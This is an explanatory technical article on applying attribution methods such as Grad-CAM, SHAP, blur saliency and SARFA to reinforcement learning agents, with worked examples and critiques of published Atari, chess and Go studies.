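# Applying image-classifier attribution methods (Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT) to reinforcement learning agents

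## What attribution methods do and what a reinforcement learning agent computes

Attribution methods explain a neural network's output by assigning each part of the input a share of the credit. Researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers, but since about 2016 they have also applied them to reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. The result is usually a heatmap over the input. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) shows such heatmaps over frames of Pong, an Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In several frames, the heatmap for a half-trained agent is brightest around the ball, and the agent chooses to move its paddle up to meet it. A viewer is meant to conclude that the agent chose "up" because of where the ball was.

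Other Pong agents produce quite different heatmaps. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) studied an agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, their heatmap covered the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else. They concluded that the agent exploited Pong's determinism and so had little need to follow the ball frame by frame. A later critique, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), lists these claims about Pong among those that no experiment had tested. The conclusions a heatmap can support depend on which number the method explained and how it computed its scores.

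### Attribution for a classifier

An image classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class from the pixels of an image, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution for a function $f$ that maps an input with $d$ features to a single number. An attribution method returns $d$ scores that divide the credit for that number among the features. For a classifier, $f$ is normally the logit of one class. If the features are pixels, the scores form an image called a saliency map.

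A linear model shows what such scores can mean. Suppose $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, and let $x'$ be a reference input, called the baseline. Feature $i$ then contributes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and the contributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. The scores depend on the baseline as well as the model. In a deep network, a feature has no fixed weight because its effect depends on all the other features. The methods differ in what they use instead of a fixed weight.

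Gradient methods send a signal backward through the network. The simplest takes the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes when pixel $i$ changes slightly. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) notes that this requires only one forward and one backward pass. But in the linear model the derivative is $w_i$ whatever the pixel's value, so it measures sensitivity and leaves out how much the pixel contributed. Greydanus and colleagues also objected that a step in the direction of the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, so the derivative may describe changes that have no physical meaning in the game.

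Perturbation methods alter part of the input, run the network again and measure the change in output. Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small region of the game frame around a point $(i,j)$ and scored that point by

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2,$$

where $I$ is the original frame, $I'$ the blurred one and $\pi_u$ the list of logits for all the agent's actions. If the region contains the ball, the blur makes the ball's position uncertain, and a large score means that this uncertainty changed the logits a good deal. The formula has a cost that is easy to miss. Because it squares the differences and sums over all actions, the score cannot tell a viewer whether the ball counted for "up" or against it. The alteration itself can also mislead. A grey square pasted over part of a photograph removes information but adds edges and colour of its own, and these may raise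 the score of some unrelated class.

Six methods recur in the literature on agents.

- **Grad-CAM** uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late convolutional layer (a layer that applies small filters across the image) and adds the weighted maps into a coarse heatmap.
- **Integrated gradients** accumulates the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input.
- **DeepLIFT** compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the difference in output back to the input features.
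- **Layer-wise relevance propagation** starts from the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the input.
- **LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour in the neighbourhood of one input and reads the scores off that model.
- **SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, estimates each feature's Shapley value, which is the feature's average added contribution over all orders in which one could reveal the features.

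The first four are gradient methods in the broad sense that they work backward through the network, while LIME perturbs the input. SHAP has versions of both kinds. Kernel SHAP treats the network as a black box and queries it on altered inputs, while Deep SHAP uses DeepLIFT's backward rules. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for most inputs because the calculation runs over every subset of features, and $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets.

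Even on ordinary prediction tasks, these methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline or what counts as an "absent" feature. These problems also arise when the methods are applied to agents, in addition to any that are specific to reinforcement learning.

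### What the agent computes

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent receives a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward and a new state, whose probability depends only on the current state and action. In Pong, the state is what the screen shows, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward comes from points won or lost. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so many Atari agents receive a frame stack, which is several consecutive frames joined into one input. The agent of Greydanus and colleagues instead took one frame at a time and used a recurrent layer to carry information forward.

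The agent's aim is to collect a large return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given step onward:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Greydanus and colleagues used, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often a probability for each action in each state. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on.

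Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to approximate some of these functions, and the choice of functions determines which outputs an attribution method can explain. A deep Q-network outputs one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value when it is not exploring. A policy network outputs a probability for each action. An actor-critic agent has both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the value function (the critic). Greydanus and colleagues used an agent whose actor and critic shared a single network, with one unit in the last layer for each action and one more for the value. Weitkamp and colleagues also used an actor-critic agent, but explained only the actor's score for an action.

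In all these examples the actions are discrete, meaning the agent picks from a list. Pong's list has six actions, three of which duplicate the others. A robot arm needs continuous actions, such as a torque for each joint. Its policy network typically outputs the torques, or the mean and spread of a distribution over them, rather than a logit for each possible action.

### Four things a classifier has and an agent lacks

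An image classifier has one natural output to explain. If it labels a picture "cat", the obvious target is the cat logit. For an agent, the target could be the logit of the chosen action, its Q-value, the critic's value estimate or one of seven joint torques, and the attributions for these outputs can differ widely. Greydanus and colleagues found that the highest-scoring regions for the actor were generally very different from those for the critic. A heatmap is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which output it explains.

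**Independent inputs.** Supervised learning usually assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Game frames break this assumption because successive frames are nearly identical and the policy determines which states the agent visits. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) clusters the states that its agents visited. Ordinary clustering assumes independent data, so the paper modifies the algorithm to account for each state's neighbours in time. For attribution, the problem first arises in choosing a "typical" input to compare against, because what is typical changes whenever the policy does. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) defines a hidden feature by averaging over the states that the agent's own policy visits, so this average goes out of date as training continues.

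Features within one input also depend on each other, but common approximations of SHAP assume they are independent. That assumption is already doubtful for the pixels of a photograph, and a frame stack adds dependence across time. Erasing the ball from one frame of four gives the network an input in which the ball vanishes and returns, which no real game would produce. The network's response to that input may reveal little about how the agent plays.

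A photograph's label allows a rough check of a classifier's heatmap. If the label is "dog" and the heatmap covers the grass, either the classifier or the map is suspect. A Pong frame has no label giving the right move. The agent learns from rewards that may come long after the action that earned them, and Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, list these delayed rewards among the reasons so little work on explanation dealt with agents. Without a label, people tend to judge a map by whether it covers what they would look at, which can badly mislead them. Zahavy and colleagues give an example from Seaquest, a submarine game in which a few pixels show whether the submarine has picked up a diver. Having a diver determines whether surfacing refills the air supply or costs a life. A correct map might highlight those pixels and almost nothing else, and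 a viewer who expected it to highlight sharks and torpedoes could easily think it had failed.

An agent's action changes the next state and, through it, all later rewards, whereas a classifier's output does not affect its next input. A heatmap for a single step covers only the values computed at that step, so it omits a feature's effect on later states and rewards. Beechey and Şimşek therefore distinguish three things to explain: the agent's behaviour (the probability of an action), the outcome (the expected return that follows) and the prediction (an estimate of that return). To explain an outcome, they ask what return would follow if the policy lacked certain features in one state and then carried on as usual. A single pass through a policy network cannot compute that return. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) make a related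 argument about counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to the input that would alter the decision. They argue that the definition used for classifiers does not carry over directly, because an agent acts in sequences and has goals.

The Pong heatmaps from the beginning of this section show how easy it is to overlook this last difference. One of the experimenters played the game, and the team fed the recorded frames to both a half-trained and a fully trained agent so that the sample would favour neither. The agents' choices therefore had no influence on the frames that followed. The maps describe what each agent's network computed in positions that a human had reached, some of which that agent might never reach in its own play.

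### How the transfer began and how far it has gone

The simplest gradient method was the first to be applied to reinforcement learning agents. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built a Q-network with two streams, one for the value of a state and one for the advantage of each action (its Q-value minus the state's value). They computed the derivatives of each stream with respect to the input frames, following a 2013 method for image classifiers. In the racing game Enduro, the map for the value stream highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The map for the advantage stream stayed almost empty until a car was directly ahead, when the choice of action began to matter. Early in 2016, Zahavy and colleagues used the same kind of map to find which pixels most affected the values predicted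 by deep Q-networks. In late 2017, Greydanus and colleagues described these maps as the main visualization tool for deep reinforcement learning agents, but complained that their quality was generally poor.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives a rough count of later work, up to 2024. It lists 54 works that explain an action by the importance of features in the state. Of these, 32 use saliency maps, 15 of them based on attention mechanisms (modules inside the network that weight parts of the image), 10 on perturbation and 7 on gradients. Four of the seven gradient works use Grad-CAM. Another 13 works use SHAP and 3 use LIME, although the survey gives a combined total of 15. Most of the rest construct counterfactual states.

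Saulières warns that his coverage of saliency maps is not exhaustive, and his gradient list omits the Enduro maps of Wang and colleagues. His table also has no row for integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, though DeepLIFT appears as Deep SHAP in five of the 13 SHAP works. Saulières counts far fewer works on agents that use LIME than SHAP. This is a little surprising, because *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) names LIME and SHAP as the two most frequent methods for assigning importance values to inputs.

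SHAP has also spread beyond games. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies it to a controller for industrial compressed air and tracks the scores over a control schedule, while *ReShap* (2026) deals with agents that have many inputs and actions. Of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières reviews, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method in the field, so a high count in his table is mainly evidence that a method is popular.

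## Choosing which output of the agent to explain

An attribution method explains a single number, but an agent's network outputs several at every step. Researchers can also combine these outputs into other targets, such as the difference between the two highest Q-values. The choice of target determines what the heatmap explains, whichever method computes the scores.

| Target output | Question it answers |
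|---|---|
| Logit of action $a$ | What raises or lowers the raw score for $a$? |
| Probability of $a$ | What makes $a$ more or less likely, given all the alternatives? |
| Q-value $Q(s,a)$ | What raises the predicted return if the agent takes $a$ now? |
| Advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ | What makes $a$ better or worse than the policy's average choice here? |
| State value $V(s)$ | What makes this situation good or bad under the current policy? |
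| Difference $Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$ | What favours $a$ over $b$? |
| Mean of a continuous action | What pushes the command up or down? |

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a feature that raises all the logits by the same amount is credited in the map for any one of them without affecting what the agent does. Probabilities avoid this problem, but they barely respond to changes in the logits when they are close to 0 or 1. At a probability of 0.999, the derivative with respect to the action's own logit is only about 0.001. Greydanus and colleagues preferred logits for their Atari agents because the maps were sharper.

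A continuous action has no list of alternatives to compare it with. If the target is the mean steering angle or a joint torque, a positive score means that the feature increased that value. The map for such a target doesn't show what determines the spread of the action distribution.

### A worked example with two Q-values

In a game like Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the Q-values for "right" and "left" are each the sum of three contributions, measured from a baseline at which both Q-values are zero.

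| Feature | $Q(\text{right})$ | $Q(\text{left})$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining lives | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Remaining bricks | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ball position | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 10.2 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

The agent moves right. Attribution to $Q(\text{right})$ gives the lives 78% of the credit and the ball 2%, so the heatmap is bright over the life counter and nearly dark at the ball. Attribution to the difference gives the ball all the credit. Both maps are correct, but only the map for the difference explains why the agent moved right. A viewer who reads the $Q(\text{right})$ map as an explanation of the move will conclude that the agent ignores the ball.

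These proportions are less extreme than those in a trained agent. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average gap of roughly 0.04 between the best and second-best Q-values, while the average state value was about 15.

If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, then $V(s)$ equals that Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage is zero in every state and there is nothing to attribute. Subtracting the average Q-value over all actions instead of $V(s)$ works better. In the example, that average is 10.1, so "right" has a margin of 0.1, all of it due to the ball.

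Explaining the difference between two Q-values gives what Gajcin and Dusparic call a contrastive explanation, which explains why an agent chose one behaviour over another. For plain gradients and integrated gradients, the scores for the difference are the scores for one Q-value minus those for the other. The subtraction requires signed scores, but many published heatmaps show absolute values. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) instead describes a separate network that outputs one map for each action, so that a viewer can compare the maps.

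One can also split a Q-value by the type of reward it predicts. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the agent learns a separate $Q_c(s,a)$ for each reward type $c$. These parts add up to $Q(s,a)$, and each gets its own saliency map. This would separate the return due to survival from the return due to bricks, but a part that is the same for every action would still not explain the choice between them.

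### Separate maps from a dueling network

In the dueling network of Wang and colleagues, the value stream outputs a single number $\hat V(s)$ and the advantage stream a number $\hat A(s,a)$ for each action. The last step combines them:

$$Q(s,a) = \hat V(s) + \Big(\hat A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'} \hat A(s,a')\Big).$$

Without the subtraction, the split would be arbitrary, because adding 5 to $\hat V$ and subtracting 5 from every $\hat A$ would leave every Q-value unchanged. The Enduro maps from the previous section are the absolute gradients $|\nabla_s \hat V(s)|$ and $|\nabla_s \hat A(s,a^*)|$, where $a^*$ is the action with the highest advantage. The score belongs in the value map because it is relevant to the expected return whichever way the car steers.

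The two streams match the textbook definitions of value and advantage only loosely. Averaging the equation over all actions shows that $\hat V(s)$ equals the mean Q-value, so the value map explains an average in which a disastrous action counts as much as the best one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the mean shifts both quantities away from their original meaning, but they accepted this because it made training more stable than subtracting the maximum.

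The advantage map has a similar weakness. The network could add the same state-dependent amount to every action's advantage, and the subtraction would cancel it. A gradient of the raw $\hat A(s,a^*)$ can therefore highlight features that have no effect on the choice of action. Computing the attribution for the whole bracket in the equation avoids this. The same calculation works for a plain deep Q-network, with the mean Q-value as one target and the chosen action's margin over that mean as the other.

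### The blur score and the regions it wrongly marks

Greydanus and colleagues drew one map for the policy and another for the value estimate. For every chosen point $(i,j)$ they mixed the frame $I$ with a blurred copy $B$ of the same frame:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + B \odot M.$$

The mask $M$ is a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the point, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They blurred only the current frame, which left the recurrent layer's memory of earlier frames intact. Scoring every fifth pixel of an 80 × 80 frame takes about 256 altered frames per map. The policy score is half the squared change in the list of logits, as given earlier, and the value score is

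$$S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2.$$

The two maps could differ in both timing and location. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted an alien while the agent was lining up a shot, and the value map highlighted the target later, shortly before the reward arrived. In Breakout, the value map was fairly inactive until the agent began to tunnel through the wall. Twenty frames later, it highlighted the far left of the bricks and continued to do so for the next 70 frames. These observations come from watching saliency videos, although the team also tested whether non-experts could use the maps to spot an overfitted agent.

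The policy score can misrepresent how much a region affects the chosen action because it sums squared logit changes over all actions. Suppose a Pong agent has logits of 3 for "up", 0 for "stay" and −4 for "down". Blurring one region raises only the logit for "down", to −1. The score is $\tfrac12 \cdot 3^2 = 4.5$, yet the probability of "up" falls only from 95% to 94%. Blurring another region lowers only the logit for "up", from 3 to 1. This cuts the probability of "up" from 95% to 73%, but the score is 2, less than half the first score. A blur that raised all three logits by 3 would score 13.5 and leave the policy unchanged.

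*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) supports the objection with an experiment on four Atari games. The experiment replaced the learned weights of deep Q-networks with random ones, starting at the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. The output layer turns internal features into action values, so randomizing it should change any map that describes the choice of action. The blur maps changed rather little. Covering regions in black instead of blurring them made no real difference, but scoring only the chosen action's output made the maps depend far more on the output layer, which suggests that the problem was mainly the sum over actions rather than the blur.

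### SARFA: specificity and relevance

Scoring only the chosen action's Q-value does not solve the problem either. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) removes whole objects from a frame and records the signed change in that Q-value, so a negative score marks an object whose removal raises the predicted return. In the Breakout example, the lives would still score 8 and the ball 0.2.

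*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates both faults with a chess position. The engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen, and a white knight protects the bishop. Removing White's queen makes every move look worse, so a score based on one Q-value highlights that queen even though it has no part in the trap. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive, so the blur score, which sums over actions, highlights the pawn.

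Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two terms. For each feature, it alters the state $s$ to $s'$, for example by removing a piece, and recomputes the Q-values of all actions that are legal in both states. The specificity term converts the Q-values into a softmax and takes the fall in the chosen action $\hat a$'s share:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a).$$

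If the queen's removal lowers all Q-values by the same amount, the softmax does not change and $\Delta p$ is zero. The relevance term leaves out $\hat a$ and applies a softmax to the remaining actions, which gives a distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$. It then measures how far the alteration moved that distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate:

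$$D = D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s')\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big), \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}.$$

$K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as they change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms,

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p},$$

which is small whenever either term is small. With $\Delta p = 0.4$, for instance, the score is 0.57 if $K = 1$ and 0.27 if $K = 0.2$.

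Whether the pawn on c6 is irrelevant depends on the question. It plays no part in the trap, but if it makes the move to b4 unattractive, it belongs in an answer to "why b6 and not b4?", and attribution to the difference between those two Q-values would give the pawn weight. SARFA's relevance term favors explanations of the chosen move itself over comparisons with other moves. This is reasonable for chess lessons, but less reasonable for someone who wants to know why a robot did not brake.

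The formula also assumes that $\Delta p$ is positive, but removing some features makes the chosen action more likely, which gives a negative $\Delta p$. With $\Delta p = -0.3$ and $K = 0.2$, the formula returns 1.2, although Puri and colleagues define the score as lying between 0 and 1.

### What the chess, Go and Atari experiments found

In their main test, Puri and colleagues studied 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000 Elo. Each player saw 15 puzzles, each either without a map or with a map from one of three methods. The methods were SARFA, the Greydanus score, and a score by Iyer and colleagues (2018), which is the drop in the chosen action's Q-value.

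| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players did better with SARFA maps than with no map, but worse with either of the other two kinds. The paper's summary of these results is unreliable. Its introduction claims improvements of nearly 25% in accuracy and 31% in time over existing approaches, but its table shows accuracy about 32 percentage points higher than with the Greydanus maps and time less than 6% shorter. The text also describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than none, but players who saw them solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players who saw no map.

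More fundamentally, the study cannot show whether the maps reflect how the engine chose its moves. Each puzzle had one correct move, and a map of the pieces involved in that move works as a hint. It would help a player just as much if the engine had found the move another way. Stockfish 10, the engine in most of the chess experiments, is also not a reinforcement learning agent. It searches ahead and evaluates positions with heuristics. An appendix repeats the illustrations with the reinforcement learning agent LeelaZero, but not the human study.

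Puri and colleagues also asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles and took the majority vote. SARFA matched these marks with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, where 1 means every marked piece outranks every unmarked one and 0.5 is chance. Either term alone scored lower, as did combining the two by their average, geometric mean or minimum. Removing a random piece the experts had left unmarked did not change SARFA's score. Like the player study, this test measures agreement with human chess knowledge.

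The choice of target changed the SARFA map in one chess position, where maps were drawn for each of the top three moves. The map for a queen move to d4 highlighted the pawn on g7, which that move protects, but the other two maps did not.

The Go comparison used one position, in which four white stones threatened three black ones. SARFA highlighted the four white stones and the black stones around them, while the Greydanus score highlighted almost everything on the board. In Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, the SARFA maps covered smaller regions than the Greydanus maps. The evidence for both Go and Atari is a handful of pictures, and a smaller highlighted region is not necessarily more accurate. SARFA also works only by removing things, so it cannot credit an empty square, which may be the reason for a chess move.

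### How far SARFA depends on the softmax

A greedy Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest Q-value without computing a softmax, so $P(s,\hat a)$ is not the probability that it takes $\hat a$. The softmax also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the true Q-values by 10 and leaves the best policy unchanged, but makes the softmax much more peaked.

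Suppose, for example, that the chosen action has a Q-value of 1 and two other actions each have a Q-value of 0. Removing feature X lowers the chosen action's Q-value to 0.5. Removing feature Y leaves it at 1 but raises the Q-value of one of the other actions to 0.9. Feature Y resembles the pawn on c6, so SARFA should rank X higher.

| Rewards multiplied by | SARFA score of X | SARFA score of Y |
|---|---|---|
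| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.37 |

The order reverses, and at the largest scale Y scores 14 times as much as X. At that scale, the chosen action's softmax probability is so close to 1 that halving its lead hardly changes it, while a rival action that almost catches up receives a quarter of the total probability. The relevance term is too weak to correct this, since $K$ for feature Y falls only to 0.59. The chosen action's margin over the average of the other two avoids this reversal. It drops by 0.5 for X and 0.45 for Y, and changing the reward scale multiplies both drops by the same factor.

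Very small gaps cause a different problem. Seaquest has 18 actions. If the best action led each of the other 17 by the average gap of 0.04, removing a feature responsible for that entire lead would give a $\Delta p$ of about 0.002. When the Q-values stay this close together, $K$ stays near 1 and the score is roughly $2\Delta p$, so the relevance term barely affects the score. Dividing the Q-values by a temperature before the softmax could bring them into a useful range, but the user would then have to justify the temperature.

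The objection mostly doesn't apply to actor-critic agents, because their policy is a softmax over logits and $\Delta p$ is a true change in the probability that the agent takes the action. *Explain Your Move* states that its method needs only $Q(s,a)$, but its Atari agents were actor-critic agents from Greydanus and colleagues, whose networks output logits and a value. Puri and colleagues presumably used the logits in place of Q-values.

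SARFA did well even on deep Q-networks when Huber and colleagues tested value and advantage separately. They started with a fully masked frame, uncovered pixels in the order each map ranked them, and recorded how quickly the Q-value or advantage of the agent's original action rose. With black masking, SARFA did best on the advantage in three of four games, while simple occlusion or LIME did best on the Q-value in every game. The ranking of the methods changed when the masking used random noise instead. It is also unclear which formula they tested, because their appendix sets $K$ equal to the divergence $D$, which would give a score of zero to any feature that affects only the chosen action. Still, as expected from the Breakout example, the other methods regularly highlighted the in-game score, while none of the SARFA maps that the team inspected did.

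## Grad-CAM on Atari agents

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a coarse heatmap for a chosen output of a convolutional network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied it to image classification, image captioning and visual question answering. They also named reinforcement learning as a use, because the method needs only a convolutional layer and a differentiable output.

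Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of responses called a feature map. One filter might respond to small bright spots and another to vertical edges. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, whose maps still follow the layout of the image but whose filters respond to more complex patterns than those in earlier layers.

To explain action $a$, one runs the frame through the network and picks the action's score $y^a$, usually its logit or Q-value. A backward pass gives the derivative of $y^a$ with respect to every cell $A^k_{ij}$ of every feature map $k$. Averaging these derivatives over the $Z$ cells of a map gives the map a single weight, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of all the maps:

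$$\alpha_k^a = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^a}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^a A^k\Big).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative sums with zero. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells, then enlarges the grid $L^a$ to the size of the frame. The calculation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, whereas a blur map needs a new forward pass for every altered frame. Grad-CAM does not satisfy completeness, because the cells of $L^a$ need not add up to a difference in $y^a$.

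### A 7×7 grid over an 84×84 frame

The standard deep Q-network, which DeepMind published in 2015, takes 84 × 84 pixel frames and has three convolutional layers without edge padding, each of which shrinks the grid.

| Layer | Filter | Step | Output grid | Input pixels behind one cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 | 8 × 8 |
| 2 | 4 × 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 | 20 × 20 |
| 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 | 36 × 36 |

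Each grid size is $(\text{input width} - \text{filter width})/\text{step} + 1$, so the first layer gives $(84-8)/4+1 = 20$. For the last column, neighbouring cells in layer 1 start 4 pixels apart, so four in a row span $8 + 3\cdot 4 = 20$ pixels. Cells in layer 2 start 8 pixels apart, so three in a row span $20 + 2\cdot 8 = 36$ pixels.

One cell of the final grid responds to 18% of the frame, although the enlarged heatmap draws it as a patch of about 12 × 12 pixels, or 2%. In an 84 × 84 frame, the Pong ball is only a pixel or two wide. When it is near the middle, it falls within the receptive fields of four or five cells in each direction, so 16 to 25 of the 49 cells can respond to it. A bright patch over the ball could also come from a paddle 15 pixels away.

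Enlarging the grid also shifts the highlights. The centres of the cells' receptive fields are 8 pixels apart, but interpolation spreads the cells 12 pixels apart to fill the frame. Highlights therefore stay in place at the middle of the frame but move outward by about 12 pixels at the edges. For example, a pattern in column 66, the centre of the rightmost cell's receptive field, appears in the heatmap near column 78. In Pong, the paddles are close to the left and right edges, where this error is largest.

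Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer gives a heatmap with a finer grid. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that in ResNets, a family of very deep classifiers, the heatmaps became much worse at distinguishing classes as they moved from deep layers to shallow ones. For an agent, this would mean that the finer heatmaps differ less between actions.

### Time, negative evidence and position

The standard network takes a stack of four frames as the channels of one image, and every filter in the first layer sums over all four. Each cell of a feature map therefore combines the four frames into a single number, so the heatmap has no time axis. Researchers usually overlay the heatmap on the newest frame. A highlight just behind the ball might come from the ball's earlier position, but Grad-CAM cannot identify which frame produced it. Gradients with respect to the input pixels, however, keep a separate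 value for each frame.

Selvaraju and colleagues justified the ReLU by arguing that pixels with negative scores probably belong to other classes. This makes sense for a photograph with a cat on one side and a dog on the other, but actions do not occupy separate parts of a game frame, and the same object can raise the score for one action and lower it for another. Suppose the submarine in Seaquest stays still because a shark on its right makes moving right dangerous. The shark lowers the score for "right" but may add nothing to the score for "stay", in which case the map for "stay" omits the shark.

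Grad-CAM loses information about position in a deep Q-network when it averages the derivatives over each feature map. The averaging loses nothing in classifiers that average each of their last feature maps and pass the averages to a single linear layer, because every cell in a map has the same influence on the output. The deep Q-network instead feeds all $7 \times 7 \times 64 = 3136$ values into a dense layer, which gives each position its own weight. An agent needs these separate weights because its choice of action often depends on where an object is.

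Suppose a feature map detects the ball in Pong, and the agent's paddle is level with the middle row of the map's 7×7 grid. Activation in the three rows above the paddle raises the score of "up" by 1 per unit, activation in the three rows below lowers it by 1 per unit, and activation in the middle row has no effect. The average derivative is $(21-21)/49 = 0$, so Grad-CAM gives the map no weight and leaves the ball out of the heatmap, even though the ball's position alone decides the move. If the paddle drops to the fifth row, the average becomes $(28-14)/49 \approx 0.29$, and the heatmap highlights the ball as evidence for "up" even when the ball is below the paddle. Multiplying each activation by its own derivative, without averaging first, would avoid both errors.

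Some agents have a recurrent layer after the convolutional ones. An action's score then depends partly on what that layer has stored from earlier frames, but the heatmap covers only the current frame.

### The first studies on games

*Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (2018) used Grad-CAM on a convolutional policy with the probability of an action as the target. Weitkamp and colleagues instead used the actor's logit as the target, and trained agents on Pong, BeamRider (a shooting game) and Seaquest. Their fully trained agents, which had seen at least 40 million frames, averaged 21 points in Pong, the maximum, and 4,659 in BeamRider. Their half-trained agents averaged 15 and 1,597.

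Weitkamp and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM's final ReLU with an ELU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns a negative value $x$ into $e^x - 1$. They cited the "dying ReLU" effect, in which units get stuck at zero during training, but this is a weak reason because the last step of Grad-CAM has no trained weights. The change does let some negative evidence through. They describe their maps as ranging from 0 to 1, which requires rescaling. If they rescaled from the lowest cell to the highest, cells with sums of 2, 0 and −3 would become 1, 0.32 and 0, so a region that contributed nothing would appear at about a third of full brightness.

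This may explain one of the failures Weitkamp and colleagues report, in which the map for some Pong frames was faintly bright over the whole field except at the ball. Strong negative evidence at the ball and sums near zero elsewhere would produce such a map. They suggested that these maps might still reflect some pattern. When the highlights in BeamRider lay beside the enemies, they proposed that the agent might be calculating trajectories or safe places to move. They read scattered highlights in Seaquest as a sign that the agent was indifferent between actions. Interpretations this flexible can be made to fit almost any heatmap.

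In BeamRider, the player can save torpedoes for the boss at the end of a sector, but both agents fired all of theirs at the start. In frames where a human player had kept the torpedoes, the heatmap was brightest over the three icons that show how many remain, even when the agent chose an action that would not fire one. The fully trained agent chose some version of "up", which fires a torpedo, in 219 of 300 frames. The counts support the claim that it had not learned to save torpedoes. The heatmap is weaker evidence, because an icon that raised every action's logit equally would also be bright in every action's heatmap.

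In Seaquest, the agent died because it never surfaced for air, and the heatmap was dark over the oxygen bar. Weitkamp and colleagues suggested that the agent had not connected an empty bar with the end of the game. All their evidence is visual and comes from frames they selected by hand. They left a user study or an automatic measure for future work.

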